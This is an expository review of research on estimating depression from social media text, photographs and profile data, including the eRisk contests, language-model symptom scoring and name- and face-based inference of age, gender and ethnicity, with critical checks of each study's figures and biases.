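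The topic most strongly linked to depression included the words "hospital" and "surgery". Eichstaedt and colleagues note that people with depression visit emergency departments more often. But people who often see doctors also have more chances to have a diagnosis recorded, so these words may partly predict whether a diagnosis was recorded rather than whether someone has depression.

### The eRisk contests

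Results from separate studies are hard to compare because they draw on different users and labels. eRisk, an annual contest held at the CLEF conference since 2017, gives all teams the same data. In its early-detection task, a server releases each Reddit user's writing in chronological instalments. After each one, a system must either wait or raise an alert, which it cannot withdraw.

The organisers reduce a system's F1 if it is slow. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, give the penalty for a correct alert after k instalments as:

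penalty = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0078 × (k − 1))) − 1

The penalty is zero for an alert after the first instalment, about 3% after the eighth and 26% after the 69th. The score uses the median penalty over all correctly flagged users.

In 2025 each instalment was a whole discussion thread, including what other people wrote, because a bland remark can mean something different when it replies to a plea for help. The test data had 102 users labelled as depressed and 807 others. The labels came from assessors, not from questionnaires or medical records. The HIT-SCIR team's system did best, with a sensitivity of 94% and a positive predictive value of 77%, for an F1 of 0.85, after a median of eight threads. It found about 96 of the 102 and wrongly flagged about 29 of the 807. Two of the 12 teams flagged nearly everyone, which gave them perfect sensitivity but an F1 of 0.20.

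"Early" here means after reading only a few of a user's threads, not early in an illness. The depressed users' threads covered more than four and a half years on average, and the scoring does not depend on when they became ill. A system gets full credit for speed if it identifies someone from their first eight threads, even if that person has been depressed for years.

Chiu's entry for 2026 uses a small second network to decide when to stop. Its inputs are the current probability of depression, the latest change in that probability, its highest value so far, the number of words and the number of threads. Most versions raise an alert only after three confident predictions of depression in a row, so that posts from one bad evening don't trigger it. On the official test of 523 users, the version with the fewest false alarms had a positive predictive value of 80% and a sensitivity of 65%, after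 a median of eight threads. A version with simpler stopping rules had the highest F1, 0.73, but took a median of 14 threads. F1 was lower than in 2025, but the test users were different, so this doesn't mean that detection got worse.

Among the users held back for checking, nine without depression scored above 0.90 throughout, and Chiu's network could not distinguish them from depressed users. Chiu describes them as people who write empathetically about depression. The depressed users in the training data had also written about 2.6 times as much as the others at every stage, and the classifier received the word count as an input. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from how much the two groups in this collection happened to write.

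In another eRisk task, which ended in 2025, teams searched 17.5 million sentences from 9,000 Reddit users for those relevant to each of the 21 symptoms in the Beck inventory. A sentence counted only if it gave information about the writer's own state, so "I feel quite happy lately" was relevant to sadness but a general remark about sadness was not. Three annotators, one of them trained in psychology, judged the sentences that the systems had ranked highest. Of the leading run's top ten sentences per symptom, 88% were relevant according to a majority of annotators and 51% according to all three. The annotators were unanimous on 300 of the 377 sentences that a majority judged relevant to suicidal thoughts, but on only 143 of 359 for crying.

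The *eRisk* contest has since moved towards conversation, which tests interviewing more than the reading of posts. In a 2025 pilot, teams questioned 12 simulated people, whom ChatGPT played using real users' histories, and estimated each one's Beck score. Three clinicians had agreed on the correct scores. According to CLEF's *eRisk* page, teams again interview such personas in the 2026 edition.

### What large language models changed

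With large language models, a team can start a new task by writing a prompt, without the labelled posts that earlier methods needed. Gulino and Petrucci (2026), in *Depression Risk Assessment in Social Media via Large Language Models*, asked nine models whether each of eight emotions was present in Reddit posts. The best, a version of Google's Gemma 3, reached an F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.80 for an older transformer fine-tuned on the same dataset. The labels were annotators' judgements of the emotions in about 6,000 posts, so the scores measure how well the models agreed with annotators about emotions, not how well they detected depression.

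Gulino and Petrucci then converted the answers into a severity index. Suicidal intent adds 3 points, hopelessness and worthlessness add 2 each, and the other five emotions add 1 each. A total of 7 or more counts as severe, so a single post that expresses hopelessness, worthlessness, sadness, loneliness and muddled thinking qualifies. The thresholds imitate those of clinical questionnaires, which cover a week or two, a period that one post cannot cover. Gulino and Petrucci did not check the index against a questionnaire or a diagnosis. They applied it to nearly 470,000 posts, and about 43% of those in Reddit's depression forum counted as severe, against 3% in its anxiety forum. A difference of that kind is to be expected given the forums' topics.

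Finding particular symptoms is harder. *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 624 Reddit sentences that annotators had marked for the 21 symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory. Only 104 of the sentences contained any. Given just the definition of each symptom, one small Gemma model had an F1 of 0.27, averaged so that common symptoms counted for more. Adding up to 30 labelled examples per symptom lowered its F1 to 0.17, because it raised 1,708 false alarms while finding 101 of the 122 marked symptoms. The best method had a larger model condense the examples into a short written guideline for each symptom, including what should not count. This raised the small model's F1 to 0.39, the highest in the study. F1 was 0.71 for crying but zero for loss of energy, whose vocabulary overlaps with that of tiredness, a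 separate item in the inventory. All eight tested models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Words Are the Voice of the Mind*, used larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to fill in the whole Beck inventory for a user. The model first reads the posting history in chunks and builds a description of the person. Because people rarely write in the terms of a questionnaire, it rewrites each question as several searches in everyday language and retrieves the closest posts. It then separates direct evidence, such as a complaint about insomnia, from indirect evidence, such as a change of routine, and scores each question. The total places the user in one of four bands from minimal to severe.

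The test data came from eRisk's 2020 and 2021 editions, and the labels were users' questionnaire scores. Matching these scores is a stricter test than matching annotators' labels, because the scores did not come from the posts. The table shows the share of users whom each method put in the right depression severity band, with ranges covering the results from different language models.

| Method | 2020 users | 2021 users |
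|---|---|---|
| Best older method, built on manually annotated posts | 50% | 51% |
| Earlier method with language models | 23–36% | 16–35% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 34–40% | 44–52% |

Choosing a band at random would be right a quarter of the time on average. On the 2021 users, GPT-5.2 scored 16% with the earlier method and 48% with the new one, so the method made a large difference. But the new method did clearly worse than the best older one on the 2020 users and only matched it on the 2021 users. Even that tie may overstate the new method's performance. The older results for 2021 all correspond to whole numbers of people out of 80, while several of the new ones fit 71 (47.89%, for example, is 34 of 71), so Xu and colleagues may have scored their method on fewer users.

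In both years, the best versions of the new method gave estimates of the total score that were off by about ten points out of 63 on average. The mild depression band covers only six points and the moderate band nine, so an error of that size usually puts a user in the wrong band. The bands also differ between studies. A total of 12 counts as minimal depression in Xu and colleagues' work but would count as mild in the 2025 eRisk pilot.

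The clear advantage of the newer systems is that they explain their scores. The method of Xu and colleagues returns the posts behind each score with a short rationale, which a clinician could check, whereas a logistic regression on thousands of word counts provides little that a clinician could read. The Chinese dataset *CNSocialDepress* contains explanations that psychology experts wrote for the same purpose. For each user, the experts assessed six areas, including medical treatment, physical symptoms, negative emotions and possible causes such as family conflict, and listed the posts that supported each assessment.

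The experts marked 9,123 relevant passages from the users who had disclosed a diagnosis and 1,183 from the 117 who had not, or about ten for each of the 117. Negative emotion was the most common kind in this second group. A model could therefore list real, gloomy posts for many people who are not depressed, and a clinician who saw only that list might find it convincing. References to treatment separated the groups far better, with 555 passages from the users who had disclosed a diagnosis and two from the others, but the researchers had chosen the first group because its members had written about a diagnosis.

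## Estimating depression from profile pictures and posted photographs

People who write little may still post photographs, and most accounts have a profile picture. Pictures can also show things that users would not put into words. Someone who has stopped seeing friends, for example, may post fewer group photographs without mentioning loneliness. *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* (Reece and Danforth, 2017) cites earlier research in which people with depression preferred darker and greyer colours than healthy people did.

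### What software measures in a picture

Researchers usually describe the colour of each pixel in a digital photograph with three numbers. Hue is its position on the colour wheel, from 0 to 360 degrees, where 0 is red and 60 is yellow. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for a vivid colour, and brightness runs from 0 for black to 1. Researchers describe a photograph by averaging these numbers over its pixels, and can then average the results over a user's photographs to describe the user.

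Guntuku and colleagues also counted how many distinct hues each picture contained, and combined brightness and saturation into scores for emotional effect. They took the weights from an experiment on how people respond to colours:

pleasure = 0.69 × brightness + 0.22 × saturation

arousal = 0.60 × saturation − 0.31 × brightness

A pale grey wall with a brightness of 0.8 and a saturation of 0.1 scores 0.57 for pleasure and −0.19 for arousal. A vivid red jumper with a brightness of 0.6 and a saturation of 0.9 scores 0.61 for pleasure and 0.35 for arousal.

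A neural network trained on rated photographs assessed the photographic quality of each picture. It gave an overall aesthetic score and separate scores for features such as lighting, symmetry, colour harmony and motion blur.

To find out what the pictures showed, the team sent them to a commercial tagging service and kept the ten most likely tags for each, such as "cat" or "beach". They then grouped tags that often occurred together. They also used a neural network, VGG-Net, to estimate the probability that a picture contained each of 1,000 kinds of object. From one of the network's inner layers they took another 4,096 numbers, which can improve predictions but have no simple meaning.

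Face-analysis software counts the faces in a picture and measures each one's size, head angle and degree of smiling. It also scores six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. These scores describe an expression, and people often smile for a camera whatever their mood. Some programs also estimate age, gender and ethnicity from a face. Optical character recognition can extract words from a picture, which is useful because many users post quotations as images.

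### Instagram photographs grouped by day

Reece and Danforth recruited 166 Instagram users, 71 of whom had a history of depression, through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of the 509 people who began the survey, 221 refused to share their Instagram data. For each of the participants' 43,950 photographs, the researchers recorded the average hue, saturation and brightness, the number of faces, the numbers of likes and comments, and whether the user had applied an Instagram filter. Their model also used the number of posts per day.

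The depressed group's photographs were bluer, darker and greyer, and received more comments but fewer likes. They were more likely to include a face, but had fewer faces on average. Depressed users applied filters less often, and when they did, they disproportionately chose Inkwell, which turns a photograph black and white. The healthy group favoured Valencia, which lightens the image.

Other paid workers rated 13,184 of the photographs for how happy, sad, interesting and likable they seemed. They found the depressed group's photographs sadder and less happy. But the ratings were almost unrelated to how blue, dark or grey a photograph was, so the colour measurements were not simply detecting sad scenes.

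Reece and Danforth combined each person's photographs from a single day into a "user-day" and treated each user-day as a separate case, because someone with a diagnosis is not necessarily depressed every day. This produced 24,713 cases from 166 people, or about 149 per person. Guntuku and colleagues object that the study had measured depression only once per person, as a lasting trait. A person's days also resemble one another, since the same user may photograph the same dim flat all winter, so 24,713 user-days contain far less evidence than 24,713 people would. The main text does not say whether Reece and Danforth tested the model on new people, so it may also have performed better by recognising individuals. The same is possible in their Twitter study with other colleagues.

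Even with this possible advantage, the results were weak. The table gives the figures for user-days and for general practitioners, the benchmark also used in the Twitter study.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs | 70% | 48% | 60% |
| Only photographs from before the diagnosis | 32% | 83% | 54% |
| General practitioners | 51% | 81% | 42% |

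The model trained on all photographs flagged about half of the healthy group's days as coming from depressed users. Its F1 score was 0.65, lower than the roughly 0.70 that a rule flagging every day would have reached, given that somewhat over half of the test days came from depressed users.

Of the general practitioners' patients, 22% were depressed. At that rate, the model's positive predictive value would be about 27% using all photographs and 35% using those from before the diagnosis, both below the doctors' 42%. Reece and Danforth describe the model as a considerable improvement on the doctors based on its results in their own sample, where most of its positive predictions were right.

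It is also unclear how ill the depressed group was. According to the paper, the researchers excluded people who scored 22 or higher on the CES-D questionnaire, which would have removed those with the most symptoms. In the Twitter study, 22 was the minimum score for the depressed group, so the exclusion rule is probably misstated.

### Posted photographs and two kinds of depression score

Guntuku and colleagues made predictions for each person instead of each day, and predicted a depression score instead of a yes or no. Their main group was the 4,132 Twitter users whose depression scores a language model had estimated from their tweets. These users had posted about 700,000 tweets with pictures. The team did not use the text of those tweets to estimate the scores, so no tweet supplied both a picture and part of the depression score. The second group had filled in the Beck inventory and included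 560 people with at least 20 pictures each, 145,436 in all.

They trained one set of models to predict depression alone and another to predict depression, anxiety, age and gender together. Learning several traits at once can help because the traits are related. For the 4,096 numbers from VGG-Net, it raised the correlation with the text-estimated depression scores from 0.34 to 0.60. The best results all came from models that learned the traits together:

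| Pictures | Depression score to predict | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted pictures | Estimated from tweets | 0.619 | 38% |
| Posted pictures | Beck questionnaire | 0.167 | 3% |
| Profile picture, all features | Estimated from tweets | 0.311 | 10% |
| Profile picture, only age, gender and ethnicity | Estimated from tweets | 0.255 | 7% |

The language model's scores, which the pictures predicted with a correlation of 0.619, did not measure depression well. When the team tested the model on users who had taken the survey, its estimates correlated with their Beck scores at only 0.12. The pictures therefore mostly predicted how a person writes. Age, gender and interests affect both writing and pictures, so a teenager who tweets about a band and posts black-and-white photographs of its singer could get a high score from both without being depressed.

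The questionnaire result is better evidence about depression, but the correlation is also small, and with 560 people, chance alone could easily move it by 0.08 in either direction. A model trained on the text-estimated scores did about as well on the survey group (a correlation of 0.164) as one trained on the survey itself. Guntuku and colleagues conclude that text-estimated scores can replace survey scores in research on pictures. That may be true when survey data are scarce, but here both models explained less than 3% of the variance.

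The individual visual signs have the same weakness. In the larger group, users with higher depression scores, as estimated from their text, posted more greyscale pictures (correlation 0.30), and their pictures had less vivid colours (−0.28), less symmetry (−0.27) and fewer hues (−0.23). They posted more pictures of text and animals, and fewer of sport, crowds, meals and beaches. Guntuku and colleagues suggest that disordered, colourless pictures reflect the experience of depression, and that the subjects these users posted less often are part of a well-adjusted life.

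None of these associations was statistically significant in the survey group after correction for the number of tests. The team takes this to mean that researchers need larger samples. But 560 people are easily enough to detect a correlation of 0.30, so greyscale pictures must be much more weakly linked to questionnaire scores than to scores estimated from text.

Users with higher depression scores reportedly posted pictures that were darker and less saturated but scored slightly higher for pleasure. This is inconsistent, because the pleasure formula gives brightness and saturation positive weights, so lower values of both should lower the score. Either the formula or one of the reported figures must be wrong.

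### What a profile picture adds

The team had one profile picture from each of 3,498 users. Higher depression scores were associated with less smiling (−0.19), less joy (−0.15) and a more neutral expression (0.15), but not with more sadness. The researchers think people hide negative feelings in pictures meant for public view, so low mood shows up only as a lack of cheerfulness.

They also found that people with higher depression scores were more likely to appear alone, and compared this with the frequent use of "I" in text. Their conclusion contradicts this finding by stating that depressed users prefer profile pictures without a face. The figures support the original finding, since pictures with exactly one face were associated with higher depression scores (0.14).

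A model using all the features of a profile picture predicted depression with a correlation of 0.311. Age, gender and ethnicity, which software estimated from the face, gave 0.255 by themselves and explained about two-thirds as much variance, so much of the model's predictive power was demographic. Facial expression alone gave 0.17, aesthetic quality 0.11 and colours 0.10. These figures cannot be added up because the features overlap. Depression's correlations with smiling and joy remained after the team adjusted for age and gender.

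A profile picture is therefore much less informative about an individual than the correlation of 0.311 might suggest. If two 20-year-old women have similar profile pictures and only one is depressed, the demographic part of the model gives both the same score, which reflects the average for young women. A researcher who already knew their age and gender would learn little more from that score. Anyone who used the model to choose people for follow-up would be choosing partly by gender, age and ethnicity.

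The evidence for demographic content is even stronger for anxiety, where age, gender and ethnicity alone gave a correlation of 0.403, compared with 0.429 for all the features together.

### Combining pictures with text and social connections

Most later work uses pictures alongside text. Yazdavar, Mahdavinejad and colleagues (2019), in *Fusing Visual, Textual and Connectivity Clues for Studying Mental Health*, studied 8,770 Twitter users, 3,981 of whom they labelled as depressed. They found the depressed group by searching profile descriptions for terms from a list of 1,500 expressions of depression, compiled with clinical psychologists. According to a longer version of the paper, *Multimodal mental health analysis in social media* (2020), three judges from a psychology department then checked whether the accounts expressed depressive symptoms. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.74,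 but nobody assessed the users themselves.

In this dataset too, depressed users posted less saturated pictures, with an average saturation of 0.20 against 0.29 for the others. Lower saturation is the most consistent visual finding across the three studies. The findings on faces conflict. On Instagram, depressed users were more likely to post photographs with faces, but Yazdavar and colleagues found faces in the posted pictures of 72% of depressed users and 81% of the others. Guntuku and colleagues found no significant link between depression scores and the share of posts that showed people. In Yazdavar and colleagues' data, software found a face in the profile pictures of only 4% of depressed users and 12% of the others, so a method that depends on faces in profile pictures would not work for most of these accounts.

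Dull colours are not specific to depression. *Utilizing Instagram Data to Identify Usage Patterns Associated With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorders* reports that patients with these disorders also posted less colourful and saturated pictures than healthy volunteers. In Guntuku and colleagues' main group, greyscale pictures were more common among users with higher anxiety scores and among younger users.

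For their depression model, Yazdavar and colleagues put all the features of a user into one long list. It covered language, colours, faces, numbers of friends and followers, and the network of people who replied to one another. They discarded features that predicted no better than randomly shuffled copies. They then trained a series of small decision trees, each of which corrected errors left by the ones before it. They compared the result with simpler models on the same users:

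| Material | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only (three models) | 67–70% | 68–72% | 0.67–0.69 |
| Text and posting activity (best earlier method) | 84% | 86% | 0.85 |
| Text, pictures and network | 92% | 87% | 0.90 |

The full model was clearly better than the best text-based one, but it also had network features and a different learning method, so the comparison does not show how much the pictures contributed. The team's explanation of one user's result suggests that language could matter more than pictures. For this user, an analytical writing style lowered the log-odds of depression (a scale on which 0 means a 50% probability) by 1.41, while colourful posted pictures lowered them by 0.54 and a natural-looking profile picture by 0.25. The final estimate of the user's probability of depression was 58%.

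A more serious problem is that the model's features included profile descriptions and screen names. The researchers had selected the depressed group by terms in those descriptions, so the model received some of the words used to select them. It also measured how closely a screen name matched the list of depression terms, because many users in the group had names that mentioned suicide or anxiety. The F1 of 0.90 therefore partly measures how well the model could reproduce the original search. The team did not report a result without descriptions and screen names, which would have shown how much they mattered.

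### Newer multimodal models

Recent systems replace most hand-designed measurements with neural networks. *A Multimodal Framework for Depression Detection during Covid-19 via Harvesting Social Media* (Anshul, Pranav and colleagues, 2025) combines text, user information and features that a neural network extracts from posted pictures. It also extracts the words inside pictures and the titles of web pages users linked to.

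On a set of Twitter users from the pandemic, the model's F1 was 0.92 with all these features and 0.83 without the visual ones. The team also tested models that used no visual features but combined a transformer-based analysis of the tweets with the other text features, and the best of these reached 0.90. The pictures therefore made a large difference only when the text model was weak. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 264 users, 139 of them labelled as depressed, in which case the full model made 22 errors and the best text model made 25.

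Extracting words from pictures had a similarly small effect, with an F1 of 0.92 compared with 0.91 without it. Some of the paper's example pictures contain text about suicide, which a human reader would consider more writing than photography. On an older Twitter dataset, labelled using public statements of diagnosis, the full model reached an F1 of 0.91, and the text models with the additional features reached 0.88 to 0.89.

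*VIS-DICT* (Marvi, Keikha and Nadi, 2026) used part of the same older dataset, with 1,752 users who had stated a diagnosis and 1,752 who had never written a word containing "depress". It analysed pictures with CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. The main obstacle was that 90% of the tweets had no picture. For each word in these tweets, the method averages the CLIP features of the training pictures that accompanied that word. It then combines the averages, giving distinctive words more weight. A tweet about a beach therefore gets the features of a typical beach picture.

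The invented features come entirely from the tweet's words, so they add no new evidence about its author. On single tweets, filling the gaps with zeros gave an F1 of 0.762, and using the invented features raised it only to 0.767. Real pictures helped more, but not always. Among roughly 10,000 test tweets with a picture, adding the picture corrected 608 wrong predictions from the text and changed 487 correct ones to wrong.

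To classify each user as a whole, Marvi and colleagues gave another network up to 512 of the user's tweets in order, and reached an F1 of 0.945 and an AUC of 0.989. They had removed the tweet in which each depressed user announced the diagnosis, but other tweets about depression could remain. Because no tweets in the comparison group used the word "depression", the text alone could distinguish many of the depressed users from that group.

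Their model also did surprisingly well with pictures alone, distinguishing the two groups' tweets from a single picture with an AUC of 0.94. One photograph is unlikely to reveal that much about a person's mood, so the groups may simply post different things. If the depressed group included as many fan accounts as in the 2015 contest data, the model could have associated pictures of celebrities such as Harry Styles with depression.

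## Estimating age, gender and ethnicity from names, usernames, biographies and faces

When Guntuku and colleagues predicted depression from profile pictures, much of the predictive power came from the age, gender and ethnicity that software had estimated from the face. Studies that compare depression between groups depend even more on such estimates, which can be based on an account's name, username, biography, posts and picture. Few accounts have all of these, so a method's coverage (the share of users for whom it gives an estimate) matters as well as its accuracy.

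### Names

Most name-based tools look a name up in records that also state people's gender or race. If 77% of the people named Leslie in the records are women, the tool gives every new Leslie a 77% probability of being a woman. Many researchers then pick the more likely category, which classifies every Leslie as a woman and mislabels the other 23%.

These probabilities hold only for people like those in the records. For example, Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States but a man's in Italy. The right probability also depends partly on whether the person is depressed. If women have depression twice as often as men, about 87% of depressed Leslies would be women.

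*Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023) compared the results of such tools with how 19,924 scholars who had published in sociology, economics and communication described themselves. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, misclassified 4.6% of them, excluding those whose names it couldn't classify. Scholars sign articles with their real names, but Twitter users often don't use theirs, and name matching in one of the Microsoft studies classified only about 65% of Twitter users.

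Researchers can choose to accept only a tool's high-confidence answers. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, which tests three name-to-gender services, reports that this led to fewer mistakes among the names classified but left many more people without a label, especially people from Asian countries.

Ethnicity is harder to estimate than gender. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin* tests one commercial service, which identified most Polish, Pakistani and Vietnamese names but did poorly on Nepalese and Tanzanian ones and failed on many from Latin America. In the United States, the standard method combines a surname with a home address. It is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), and it calculates, for each group:

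probability of group ∝ share of the surname's bearers in the group × share of the group living in the area

Suppose 60% of people with a person's surname are White and 40% are Black, and the person's neighbourhood is home to one in 10,000 White Americans and three in 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black, so the probability that the person is Black rises from 40% to 1.2 / (0.6 + 1.2) = 67%.

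Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, tested methods of predicting race from names on North Carolina voters who had stated their race when registering. The sample had equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters and somewhat fewer Asian voters. Predictions from surnames alone were correct for about 64% of voters, and adding the voter's census tract, a small neighbourhood unit, raised this to 74%. A neural network using full names reached 78%. Social media accounts rarely show a home address, so the surname-only figure is the more relevant one for BISG, and it applies only to users who give a real surname.

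### Usernames and biographies

A username such as "surfergirl_98" contains no name to look up, but software that reads it character by character can still learn that "girl" usually indicates a woman. The "98" may be a birth year, which would make the user about 28 in 2026, but it could also be a shirt number or a number added because "surfergirl" was taken.

Some biographies state an age outright. Yazdavar and colleagues searched their 8,770 Twitter users' profiles for three patterns: "I am X years old", "Born in X" and "X years old". This method is probably accurate when a pattern matches, but only 1,061 users (12%) gave an age. In the depressed group, 21% gave an age and 23% gave a gender, compared with 5% and 12% in the comparison group.

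The team suggests that vulnerable users disclose more about themselves, but it found the depressed group by searching profile descriptions, so everyone in that group had written something there. Among users who gave an age, the median was 17 in the depressed group and 19 in the comparison group, so a study restricted to them would mostly describe teenagers and students.

### Weighted word lists

For users who state nothing, researchers can estimate age or gender from the words in their posts. A weighted word list gives each word a number that reflects how strongly it goes with being older or younger:

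estimated age = constant + sum of (word's weight × word's uses ÷ total words)

Suppose Ana, the invented user from earlier, has written 2,000 words, and the list has a constant of 24 and the three words below. The weights are also invented.

| Word | Uses | Relative frequency | Weight | Contribution (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homework | 6 | 0.003 | −900 | −2.7 |
| lol | 20 | 0.010 | −150 | −1.5 |
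| daughter | 2 | 0.001 | +1,800 | +1.8 |

Ana's estimated age is 24 − 2.7 − 1.5 + 1.8 = 21.6. If she is a 45-year-old teacher who complains about marking homework, the estimate is badly wrong. Short histories are also risky, because a single "daughter" in 200 words would add nine years. A list for gender works the same way, except that the total determines which of two categories she is assigned to.

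Yazdavar and colleagues estimated age and gender using word lists that other researchers had built from the posts of 75,394 Facebook users. Their paper omits the constant from the age formula, which must be a mistake, since Ana's age would then be −2.4. The gender list was correct for 82% of the users who had stated their gender.

Using word lists to estimate age is a problem in research on depression because frequent use of "I" and "me" is a sign of both depression and youth. Among users who gave their age, self-references made up 14% of the words of the youngest group and under 8% of those of people aged 46 and over. A researcher whose list relies on such words could mistake a depressed 40-year-old for someone younger, and so overestimate depression among young people.

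### Faces

To estimate age and gender from a picture, software first looks for a face and locates features such as the eyes and mouth. A neural network trained on labelled photographs then chooses a gender and an age. Yazdavar and colleagues compared this with the word lists:

| Material | Depressed / comparison users with a face | Gender accuracy, depressed / comparison | Age accuracy (average) |
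|---|---|---|---|
| Profile picture | 4% / 12% | 92% / 90% | 0.51 |
| Posted pictures | 72% / 81% | 58% / 51% | 0.53 |
| Words in posts | face not needed | 82% / 82% | 0.60 |

Profile pictures gave the most accurate gender estimates, at 92%, but only for the few users whose pictures had a detectable face. Out of 1,000 depressed users, software would find a face for about 40 and get the gender right for about 37. The word list would get about 820 right if all of them had written enough. The 92% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 98%, which suggests that it comes from only about 50 people. Posted pictures usually contain a face, but often not the user's, which probably explains why they were little better than chance.

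The age estimates are less accurate than the figures suggest. The team divided users into age bands and, for the word list, the accuracy in each band equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would score 0.5. Estimates from the pictures scored barely higher than that. The word list correctly placed only 23% of the depressed users and 14% of the comparison users who belonged in the youngest band, although most of the depressed users were in that band.

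The share of users with a detectable face also varies with age. Software found a face in the profile pictures of under 3% of the depressed users in the youngest group and about 14% of those in the oldest, so a study that relied on profile faces would miss the youngest users most often.

### How well software now estimates age from a good photograph

Facial age estimation has improved since then, at least on suitable photographs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing test that any developer can enter. NIST reports that the best algorithm in 2014 had a mean error of 4.3 years on a collection of visa photographs and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean error of 3.1 years for the best algorithm on the same collection.

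Their August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms and about 11 million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. For people aged 18 to 24, mean errors ranged from 1.9 to 10.5 years. The algorithm with the 10.5-year error, which was on visa photographs, was off by only 2.8 years on mugshots, so accuracy can depend heavily on the kind of photograph. Nearly every picture in the test showed a usable face, and no algorithm failed to process more than 4% of any collection. Social media profile pictures also include pets, cartoons and sunsets, so these results are weak evidence of how many users the software could cover.

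Much of the demand for this software now comes from age limits. Under a rule called Challenge 25, a shop or website accepts anyone the software estimates to be at least 25 and asks everyone else for further proof of age. The seven-year margin above a legal limit of 18 allows for errors. On the immigration office photographs, the share of 14- to 17-year-olds whom the algorithms wrongly accepted ranged from 0.2% to 34% for boys and from 0.9% to 36% for girls. Thirty of the 33 algorithms accepted girls more often. One from the company Yoti would have accepted about 0.8% of boys and 5.6% of girls.

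Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest error rate for Challenge 25 in NIST's May 2026 results was 1.7%. NIST seems to have calculated the 2025 rates differently, so the two years' figures do not show a trend. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends* (Singal, 2026) reports that algorithm rankings change with the ages, demographic groups, image resolution and age threshold that the tester chooses.

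This task is harder for social media platforms. An Australian law that took effect in December 2025 requires large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. A mean error of two or three years is too large to reliably separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, and a seven-year margin would send many adults to a further check. Platforms can also use the birth date a user entered, the accounts they follow and the videos they watch. NIST's test does not cover predictions from behaviour, which can go wrong in the same way as word lists, for example by classifying a father who watches cartoons with his daughter as a child.

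### M3, a classifier that combines the inputs

Wang, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data*, built a classifier called M3 to correct for differences between Twitter users and the general population. M3 works in 32 languages. It uses a user's profile picture, displayed name, username and biography to estimate gender, age band (up to 18, 19 to 29, 30 to 39, or 40 and over) and whether the account belongs to an organisation. It does not estimate ethnicity.

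The team deliberately left out posts because many users appear only once in a random sample of tweets, which leaves very little text to match against a word list. Leaving out posts also avoids using the same words to estimate both a user's age and whatever else the researcher is studying, such as depression.

M3 uses one neural network to analyse the picture and others to process the name, username and biography one character at a time, in both directions, along with the language of the text. Further layers combine the results and produce a probability for each category. During training, the team hid each input a quarter of the time so that M3 could still give an estimate for an account with no biography or picture.

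The first training labels came from phrases such as "mother of two wonderful kids" and "26 y/o dude" in biographies, and from tweets wishing users a happy birthday. The researchers then replaced the word in the biography that gave away the label with a neutral marker, so that M3 would learn from other clues. Depression researchers who label users by keyword often fail to report this precaution.

Most of these labels came from English-speaking users. To get more, the team ran the picture network on 37 million unlabelled profiles and kept its high-confidence predictions. They expected faces to give similar clues whatever language the users wrote in. They then trained the text networks on those users' names and biographies. The team also translated biographies word by word. They ended up with 14.5 million examples for gender, but only 2.6 million for age.

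The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

| Test users and inputs | Gender | Age band | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly English, all inputs | 0.918 | 0.522 | 0.898 |
| Mostly English, text only | 0.905 | 0.493 | 0.823 |
| Mostly English, picture only | 0.743 | 0.349 | 0.837 |
| 32 languages, all inputs | 0.915 | 0.425 | 0.898 |
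| 32 languages, random guessing | 0.494 | 0.211 | 0.466 |

M3 predicts gender well but age poorly, even with only four age bands. Its age scores varied widely between languages, from 0.28 for Bosnian to 0.73 for Slovenian and Welsh, although each language had at most 200 users. The displayed name alone gave a gender score of 0.828, so the username and biography added useful information.

Paid workers labeled the 32-language test by looking at the same profiles as M3. The team kept a label only if at least two of three workers agreed, which removed many of the hardest cases. The 0.915 for gender therefore measures how often M3 agrees with people's impressions of fairly clear profiles, which may differ from how users describe themselves.

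M3 recognised 99% of personal accounts and 81% of organisations. In a sample of 1,000 accounts that included 100 organisations, it would remove 81 of the organisations and about 13 real people. Removing organisations is useful in depression research because a charity's account, for example, may post about depression often.

M3 can also predict gender from pictures without a face, partly because it has learned to associate certain sports with men. This increases coverage, but M3 may wrongly label a woman as male if her profile picture shows a football match.

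The results by skin tone are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that M3 is less biased than commercial software from Microsoft and Face++, and that it is least accurate for darker-skinned men. But in their own table, M3 correctly labelled 99.7% of darker-skinned men and only 86% of darker-skinned women. It labelled the other 14% as men, which made its "man" label less reliable. The same table gives 92% for Microsoft and 99% for Face++ on darker-skinned women. These figures are odd because both sets of commercial results come from an earlier audit that found those systems least accurate for darker-skinned women. The figures may not be comparable across systems, so the claim of lower bias is not secure.

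### Whom name-based tools get wrong

In Lockhart and colleagues' survey, Genderize.io had an overall error rate of 4.6%, but it was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It misgendered 43% of Chinese women but 13% of Chinese men. It also misgendered all 139 non-binary scholars, because it has no non-binary category, and 57% of transgender scholars, mostly for the same reason. M3, which the team tested using names only, showed the same general pattern.

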